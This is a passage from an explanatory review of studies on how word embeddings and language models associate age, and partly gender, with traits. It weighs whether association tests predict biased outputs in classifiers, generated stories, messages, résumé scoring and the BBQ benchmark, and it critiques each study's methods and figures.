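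In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reduced gender bias in the labelled examples used to fine-tune RoBERTa, then checked whether association scores fell too. They used occupation prediction and coreference, with ten random starts for each version, but did not test age.

In occupation prediction, the researchers measured the correlation between the share of women in each profession and the gap in accuracy between women and men. Dropping examples until each profession had equal numbers of women and men cut this correlation from .76 to .32. The CEAT score stayed at .22, so it did not reflect this large improvement. The researchers then kept the model's vectors and retrained only the final layer, which corresponds to the weights in the invented example. The correlation rose back to .70. The vectors still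 contained the information a classifier needed to be biased, but the first set of weights had made little use of it.

In coreference, CEAT did fall along with the bias in the output. Orgad and colleagues also trained a second program to predict gender from the vectors. How well it did so was a better indicator of output bias than CEAT in both tasks, and correlated strongly with that bias in coreference. This result depends on the choice of data, however. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation tests for one task with vectors from a different set of sentences, the correlation disappeared (r² = .025).

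Bias in word vectors can pass into a system's output, even though the usual association tests are poor at predicting how much of it will. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that altering gender bias in the input embeddings of a small language model changed the bias in its later behaviour. It also cites earlier evidence that debiasing embeddings can reduce racial bias in a sentiment classifier. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested models on tasks involving hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference, and found that reducing bias before fine-tuning can also reduce it afterwards.

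### What the results for gender leave open

None of these correlations concerns age, and none comes from a sentiment classifier. The results for gender could be misleading in either direction.

In the coreference studies, the association test and the task often used the same words for jobs, which made the test scores most likely to predict the system's behaviour. The link between old age and unpleasantness is more diffuse and fairly weak, so a classifier's other weights could easily outweigh it. But a sentiment classifier has to separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones, so its weights may preserve this association better than a hate-speech detector's would. Training on labelled examples could also give "old" a negative weight, whatever the embedding contains.

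An experiment on age would not be difficult. Researchers could take the seven embeddings that Rozado tested, whose age associations differ in strength, and train the same sentiment classifier on each with the same labelled examples. They could then run the bloggers' 121 sentence pairs through the seven classifiers. Seven embeddings are too few on their own, because a correlation would need to exceed .75 to be significant, so researchers would also have to strengthen and weaken the age association artificially, as *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* did for gender.

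### Text by older people

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that there is no reason to expect association bias to correlate with fairness. They call a system fair if it works equally well for different groups of users. For age, this concerns text written by older people rather than text about them.

One thought experiment involves a population of northerners, southerners, easterners and westerners. People never use the word for their own group, but each group uses the word for one other group to complain. Southerners, for example, call things they dislike "northern". A sentiment classifier trained on everyone's text learns that "northern" is negative. If its developers remove that association, the classifier gets no better at scoring northerners' text, because northerners never use the word.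 It may get worse at scoring southerners' text, because it can no longer use the word to detect their complaints.

Removing the association would help northerners only if they used "northern" more often than other people, or in a different sense. Cabello and colleagues find little support for this assumption in social science. In widely used language models, they also found no correlation between three association measures and gaps in performance, but they tested only gender.

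The older bloggers may be an exception, because they often wrote about old age and sometimes used "gray" as encouragement. A negative association could make a tool less accurate on their writing and also lower its scores for descriptions of them. Most older people probably mention their age less often, though.

The argument does not apply to swap tests, where an association could have a large effect even if the system worked equally well for users of all ages.

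### Programs that compare vectors directly

Some programs make decisions directly from cosine similarity, with no learned weights in between. Wolfe and colleagues explain that CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of possible text labels. Suppose a user offers the labels "a healthy person" and "an ill person". If the vectors of photographs of older faces are closer to the second label's vector, CLIP will label those people as ill.

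Search programs that rank documents by cosine similarity work in much the same way. In the invented space from earlier, "lively" has a cosine of .89 with "young" and .44 with "old", so a search for "lively" would rank a profile containing only "young" above one containing only "old". Even a tiny difference can decide the order when two profiles are otherwise equal.

A WEAT score is still an imperfect predictor of what these programs do. It averages over a fixed list of pleasant words, whereas a search uses whatever the user types. Words for knowledge are more closely associated with old age than with youth in Rozado's embeddings, so a search for someone knowledgeable might favour older people. Real profiles also contain many other words, which would weaken the effect of one age word.

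An association can matter just as much when a program has no other information to use. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of Turkish, which uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". In 2016 Google Translate turned the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" into "He is a doctor", and the same sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse". The Turkish didn't specify gender, so the translation had to rely on the gender usually associated with the job. Across 50 occupations, the gender associations in a separate embedding almost perfectly predicted the translated pronoun.

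### Association tests as prompts

Researchers can use prompts to test a language model's associations even when they cannot see its vectors. Bai and colleagues (2024) turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt and compared the models' answers with their decisions. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the developers of these models had supposedly removed bias from them. Such a prompt might ask which of two names goes better with each word in a list. Writing an answer is closer to a model's ordinary use than a cosine is, but choosing between two names is still an artificial task.

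*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether the status associations in a model's answers predict its decisions. It covered eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and examined social class in Chile, not age. It used ten surnames typical of the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames show whether a model is reacting to status or just to an unusual name, a control that the usual age test lacks.

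In the association test, each model was given only a surname and had to divide 100 points among types of school or university. All eight models gave elite surnames more points for high-status institutions than they gave rare surnames, and seven gave elite surnames significantly more than common ones. Among those seven, the gap between elite and common surnames ranged from 7 points in Llama 4 Maverick to 62 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the prompt allowed the models to answer that a surname was not enough information, four always did so.

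For the decisions, the models scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The researcher changed only the candidates' surnames. In five models, including Gemini, the difference in scores between elite and common names was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a significant difference, scoring elite names 0.095 standard deviations higher, and that result would not be significant after correcting for testing eight models.

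The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was .20. This is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −.6 to .8, and the decisions varied too little for anything to predict them well. The small gaps in the decisions are stronger evidence. Gemini distinguished elite surnames from others far more clearly than any other model did, but its decisions barely differed between the two groups.

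One likely reason is that every profile contained four relevant pieces of evidence, and the main prompts also specified how to weigh them. Associations therefore had much less room to affect the result than in the Turkish sentences. Elite names still had no clear advantage when the explicit weights were removed, but they might if the request were vaguer and gave little information about each candidate. People can also keep associations out of their decisions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how well people cooperated with others.

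Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reach the opposite conclusion and include age. They argue that earlier studies found weak links because those studies measured associations and outputs in different ways. They instead applied the same test sentences and the same score to both the model's most likely continuation and its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. For gender, they tested four models on 40 occupations and found correlations of at least .94 between the two sets of scores. For age, they used questions that check whether a model relies on stereotypes, and the correlation was at least .98.

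The study shows that a model's bias on a set of questions persists when the way of asking changes. It doesn't show that a WEAT would predict anything, because the first measurement is not an association test on vectors. The age figure is also much weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only two groups, old and not old, over five random repetitions.

The age score is the share of a group's selections that come from negative questions, such as who is forgetful, and .5 means no bias. Suppose the scores are .60 for old people and .40 for others before prompting, and .51 and .49 afterwards. The correlation is a perfect 1 because old people have the higher score both times, but the gap has shrunk from .20 to .02. With two groups, a high correlation shows that the bias kept its direction, but it doesn't measure the bias's size. The correlation can also stay high while bias shrinks when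 there are more groups. In the largest Llama model, prompting cut the average gender bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation across occupations was still .94.

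## How language models write about and judge older people

Researchers have also examined what language models write and decide when a person's age is mentioned. The models often portray older people as kind but not very capable, and a test of pleasantness can easily miss this combination.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe stereotypes on two scales, warmth and competence. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and colleagues published in 2002, warmth is how friendly and trustworthy a group seems, and competence is how capable and effective it seems. People typically see older adults as warm but not very competent, and respond with pity rather than contempt.

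Benevolent ageism is the behaviour that goes with this stereotype, such as giving older people help they didn't ask for or making decisions for them. Hostile ageism includes resenting older people, excluding them or treating them as a burden.

A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant can't represent a stereotype that is high on warmth and low on competence. Suppose two descriptions of people each have warmth and competence scores from −1 to 1, and the pleasantness of a description is the average of its two scores.

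| Invented description | Warmth | Competence | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older person | .7 | −.3 | .2 |
| Younger person | .2 | .2 | .2 |

The descriptions differ by half a point on both warmth and competence, but in opposite directions, so a pleasantness test would show no age gap. If the test gave warmth more weight than competence, it would even show a bias in favour of older people. The usual age test does give more weight to warmth and feeling, since only one of its 16 attribute words, "failure", clearly concerns competence. The others include "friend", "love" and "nasty".

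In *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes* (2026), Hong and Choi measured warmth and competence separately. They asked GPT-4o and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to describe the personality of a person aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90. They then trained a regression on adjectives known to express warmth or competence and used it to score the embedding of each sentence in the descriptions.

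GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model both described people aged 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people. GPT-4o used words like "accepting" and "tolerant" for them, but also "cautious" and "vulnerable". DeepSeek's model used fewer warm words and more words like "quiet". Both models' descriptions of older people included fewer ambitions and goals.

The news outlet Herald Business reports the same pattern in 900 GPT-4o descriptions collected by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university. The descriptions also fell into three clusters: teens and twenties, thirties to fifties, and sixty and over. The KAIST study is probably the earlier one whose method Hong and Choi reused, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

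The method has two weaknesses. A prompt that gives only an age almost forces a model to generalise, whereas most real requests contain more information. The scores also come from embeddings, which may have age associations of their own. If a sentence mentions "a 70-year-old", those words could lower its competence score regardless of the rest of the sentence. Changing only the age in a finished description and scoring it again would measure this effect.

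In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism (cited in Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*). In an everyday example from a blog post by the journal Big Data & Society (2026), chatbots offered younger users "tips" and creative ideas, and older users "assistance", simplification and guidance about health.

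### Older characters in generated stories

Sojib and colleagues mainly studied fiction. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories about 22 everyday topics, including online banking, making friends and career growth. Each prompt asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. Each model wrote three stories per prompt, for a total of 594.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then coded each story for the protagonist's age, who solved the main problem and who helped. The researchers did not tell it which model had written the story or which age the prompt had mentioned.

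| | Prompt for a younger adult | Prompt for a person | Prompt for an older adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of protagonist | 23 | 30 | 72 |
| Protagonists aged 40 to 59 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Protagonist solves the main problem | 57% | 68% | 46% |

When the prompt gave no age, the models usually wrote about young adults. The protagonists' median age was 30, and only 15 of the 198 were 60 or over, all in stories by Gemini. Only 24% of these stories stated an age, so most of the ages are Claude's estimates, but the median was also 30 among the stories that stated one.

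The researchers checked this with embeddings. For each story without a specified age, they compared its cosine similarity to the same model's stories about younger adults with its similarity to those about older adults. On average, the stories without a specified age were closer to the ones about younger adults for 21 of the 22 topics, all except current politics.

A WEAT could not have revealed this kind of bias because it does not measure how often a model mentions old people.

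Gemini named 64 of the 66 older protagonists in its stories Arthur, although WordBias lists Arthur as a young name.

Sojib and colleagues emphasise that younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while people of the same age helped in only 8%. In stories about younger adults, an older character helped in 30%. But most of the people a 72-year-old could ask for help are younger, whereas a 23-year-old can ask friends or older people. Adding the two kinds of help together gives a fairer comparison. (The totals leave out stories in which the helper's age was unclear.)

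| Model | Younger protagonist gets help | Older protagonist gets help | Younger protagonist solves the problem | Older protagonist solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 76% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 67% | 64% | 33% |

In stories by Gemini and GPT-5, older protagonists got help slightly less often than younger ones and solved the main problem about as often. Only Llama, the oldest of the three models, made older characters clearly more dependent. Across all three models, the gap in problem-solving (57% against 46%) was not statistically significant. These figures are weak evidence that newer models write older people as helpless, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

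The researchers also read a selection of the stories closely. Older characters' social lives often centred on dead spouses and absent friends, while younger characters met new people. Technology reminded older characters to take their pills, while a younger one taught himself to program and automated part of his job. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him it is for his safety. In another, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer for its owner's protection.

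Sojib and colleagues took their paper's title from a story generated by Llama: "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". A sentiment tool would probably score this as positive because of "eager". The ageism is in "despite", which implies that an older woman would not normally want a change.

The quotations illustrate these patterns but don't show how common they are, because the paper gives no counts. Some stories may also criticize what they describe. One older character feels like a guest in her own life, which suggests the story presents her loss of control as a problem.

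The prompt's wording adds some uncertainty because a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader, and a model might write differently for an older reader than about an older character. Claude also rated every protagonist's warmth and competence from 1 to 7, but the paper does not report these ratings, which would have shown whether the pattern in Hong and Choi's descriptions also appears in fiction.

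### Messages aimed at different ages

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write 50-word persuasive messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy, addressed to men or women in four age groups. The prompts for the first 48 messages specified only the energy source, gender and age group. The prompts for another 1,320 also specified a US region and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy.

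For the larger set, Islam applied a WEAT to the ten nouns most typical of the models' messages to each age group. The test measured whether these nouns lay closer to words for innovation ("novel", "future") or tradition ("heritage", "wisdom"), and closer to words for energy ("active", "fast") or experience ("wise", "seasoned"). Positive scores mean that the nouns lay closer to the words for innovation or energy.

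| Model | Innovation or tradition, ages 18–24 | Innovation or tradition, 65 and over | Energy or experience, ages 18–24 | Energy or experience, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .07 | −.12 | .16 | .01 |
| Llama 3.3 | .02 | −.11 | .12 | −.12 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | .05 | −.05 | .08 | −.08 |

In all three models, the nouns for young adults lie nearer to innovation and energy than the nouns for seniors do. The scores are so small that they are probably differences between mean cosines rather than effect sizes, and the paper reports no p-values for them. Mistral's scores for the two groups are mirror images to four decimals, which is unlikely to happen by chance and may be a copying error.

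Some of the nouns name the audience. GPT-4o's list for people of 65 and over includes "senior" and "grandchild", and Llama's list for young adults includes "girl" and "bro". The position of "senior" in an embedding depends on the embedding's training text, not on the model that wrote the message. Part of each score may therefore measure the embedding's age associations rather than the model's. Removing words for age groups and family members before the test would help.

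The smaller set was supposed to measure warmth and competence, but its results are unreliable because each model wrote only four messages per age group. Islam counted words from 12 categories and defined an odds ratio that compares each age group with the other three combined. A ratio above 1 means that a group's messages contain proportionally more words from a category than the other groups' messages do.

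The published ratios for warmth range from 1.5 to 12.1 across all age groups and models, and those for coldness are all below 0.06. These can't be the ratios that the paper defines, because no category can be well above its share, or well below it, in all four groups. Islam also writes that warmth was highest for seniors, but the figures are higher for people aged 45 to 64 in all three models.

The word lists can also distort scores. "Support" counts as a warm word, so a message urging seniors to support oil and gas would score as warm. "Young" counts as an energy word and "senior" as a sign of frailty, so a message can gain points in these categories just by naming the people it addresses.

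Islam found better evidence of a warmer tone by running an emotion classifier on part of the larger set. In Llama's messages about the economy, "caring" averaged .41 for seniors and .26 for young adults, while "optimism" averaged .17 and .27, respectively. But the classifier has 28 labels, so a few differences would be significant by chance, and GPT-4o and Mistral showed no significant difference in caring on this theme.

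The clearest result is that all three models wrote significantly less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to every other age group. The results for persuasion are mixed. In the conclusion, Islam describes messages to younger people as more assertive, but GPT-4o and Llama used their most forceful language for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral used its most forceful language for seniors.

The models were prompted to write different messages for different ages, and mentioning heating bills to a pensioner may be sensible rather than prejudiced. The differences become a problem if older people get less information, or a stereotype instead of an argument, but the study did not measure either.

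### Age and gender in pictures, vectors and résumés

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined both word embeddings and a language model to study whether online sources make women seem younger than men. Their study is more about the ages that people and programs attach to women and men than about attitudes towards old age.

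The researchers began with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every source. In photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. US census data show no comparable age difference between women and men in the workforce.

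In an experiment, 459 Americans searched Google for pictures of people in various jobs or for pictures of unrelated things, such as apples. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman for a job estimated the average age in that job as 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so part of this gap may reflect what they already believed. Compared with people who had searched for unrelated things, the estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man.

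Guilbeault and colleagues placed 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", along two directions in the vectors of GPT-2 Large, one from female to male and the other from young to old. They defined each end of a direction with 50 sentences that matched those for the opposite end except for the gender or age words, such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy".

Categories' positions on the gender direction correlated at .87 with their positions on the age direction, so categories that leaned male also tended to lean old. The result held after controls for word frequency, and eight other models, including word2vec, GloVe and BERT, showed the same pattern. However, the two directions may also measure rank, which could account for some of the correlation. "Chairman of the board", for example, differs from "intern" in rank as well as age.

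The last part of the study tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that ChatGPT used in 2024. The researchers had it write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The 16 female and 16 male names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

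The model then scored these résumés from 1 to 100, along with about 5,000 written without a specified name. Older applicants got higher scores (r = .27). After controls for occupation and name, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so a 60-year-old applicant would score only 1.2 points higher than a 30-year-old. The advantage of age was greater for men by another 0.04 points per year, but young women scored higher than young men.

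The older applicants' higher scores are the opposite of what a bias against old age would produce, but they don't show that the model favours older people. The model had invented the applicants itself, and older applicants' résumés would usually show more experience, which is a good reason for a higher score. To test for age discrimination, researchers would have to keep the experience the same and change only the age or the graduation date.

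The vectors and the résumés both represent women as younger than men. But the main embedding result comes from GPT-2 Large, and the résumés come from GPT-4o mini, a much later model. A correlation of .87 also doesn't show whether the age gap in the résumés should be one year or ten. The researchers could have tested prediction directly by checking whether the occupations with the strongest associations in the vectors, out of the 54, also had the largest age gaps in the résumés.

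Names can also suggest an applicant's age. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, gave six language models 117 American names and 30 occupations. The models favoured older-sounding names for senior roles and younger-sounding names for jobs that young people usually do. Their choices followed a name's perceived age rather than the real age of people with that name.

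The job recommendations depended on whether the job itself seemed old or young. The usual age test could mislead here, since it might suggest that an employer's software would prefer the young names. An old–young direction would be a more suitable measure because it can place occupations as well as adjectives.

### Questions with no right answer

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a model fills gaps in its information with stereotypes. In one of its age questions, a 70-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall, a granddaughter asks for one at the front, and the model is asked who was hearing impaired.

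A model can choose the grandparent, the granddaughter or the correct answer, which is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Other questions include the missing information, to test whether a model still gives a stereotyped answer when the text contradicts it.

For questions without enough information, BBQ calculates a bias score like this:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

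Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and correctly declines to choose in 80. Of the other 20 answers, 16 follow the stereotype and 4 go against it. The score is:

(1 − .80) × (2 × 16/20 − 1) = .20 × .60 = .12

A score of 0 means no overall bias, 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, and −1 means that every answer reverses it. The score for questions with enough information leaves out the first factor.

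A model can get a low score by choosing both people equally often or by nearly always declining to choose. In the example, if the model declined 98 times and gave two stereotyped answers, its score would be .02, although every choice it made followed the stereotype. A model trained to be careful with such questions can therefore score well and still have strong associations, which may affect tasks where it can't decline.

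In *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs*, Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 BBQ's questions about older people and let it answer in its own words. They asked each question ten times and analysed one of the ten responses, usually a typical one. Of the 824 responses to questions that gave too little information to answer, 411 contained a stereotype or an assumption about age.

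| Subject | Responses with a stereotype | Negative about the older person | Negative about the younger person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 175 | 105 | 0 |
| Memory | 104 | 61 | 8 |
| Resistance to change | 73 | 41 | 0 |
| Work | 56 | 0 | not given |

GPT-3.5 often invented details to justify its choice. When asked whether a 28-year-old or a 62-year-old worked in tech, it made the younger one a software engineer and the older one a human resources manager. This assigns jobs by age, but it isn't insulting, and management is not a low-status job. All 14 responses about hearing and mobility also followed the stereotype of physical decline.

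Some of these answers are more defensible than others. Hearing loss becomes more common with age, so the grandparent is a reasonable guess, even if the benchmark counts guessing as an error. But GPT-3.5 wrote a dialogue in which a grandparent had reservations about same-sex marriage, when the question said only that the two were debating it and not which side either of them took.

In a quick comparison, the share of biased responses to the same questions fell from about 49% with GPT-3.5 to 17% with GPT-4. These percentages are not BBQ scores. Both models are now several generations old, so the drop is a better guide to newer models than either figure.

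Dewan and colleagues found 22 answers that avoided choosing but still repeated a stereotype. One explained that being up to date depends on the individual, but also said that older adults may find it harder to keep up with the pace of change. With BBQ's three options, this answer would have counted as unbiased. Another 191 responses explained why the question could not be answered from age alone or discussed other factors, which is more useful than a bare refusal.

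### What an association test would have suggested

The table compares the main findings with the earlier results from vectors. "Yes" means only that the direction agrees.

| Finding | Closest result from vectors | Expected? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek describe older people as warmer | In Rozado's embeddings, nice adjectives lean towards youth | No |
| They also describe them as less competent | Intelligent adjectives lean towards youth, but words for knowledge lean towards old age | Partly |
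| Stories with no stated age are about young adults | Association tests don't measure who appears | No prediction |
| Stories about older people often centre on loss | Sad adjectives lean towards old age | Yes |
| Older characters depend on others in Llama's stories, but not clearly in Gemini's or GPT-5's | Pleasantness tests don't measure dependence | No prediction |
| Messages to seniors use nouns closer to tradition and experience | Words for knowledge lean towards old age | Partly |
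| GPT-4o mini makes women younger in résumés | Female categories lean young in GPT-2 Large | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini gives older applicants higher scores | Old age is usually less pleasant than youth in static embeddings | No |
| Models favour older-sounding names for senior jobs | Old names lean less towards pleasant words in GloVe | No |
| GPT-3.5 assumes that older people are forgetful and bad with technology | About half of Uriot's embedding models linked such traits to the expected age | Partly |

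The usual pleasantness test predicts these findings poorly, mainly because most of them concern something other than pleasantness. Tests on more specific words do better. For example, a measure of sadness is a more useful guide to the stories than a general score for positive and negative words. But choosing the closest test result after seeing the finding makes the two more likely to agree, and a measure with no predictive value would get the direction right about half the time.

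To test whether a model's word vectors predict how it portrays older people, researchers would need to measure both in the same models. They could measure warmth and competence associations in a dozen open models, have each model write stories from the same prompts, and check whether the models with the largest age gaps in their vectors also portray older characters as the least capable.
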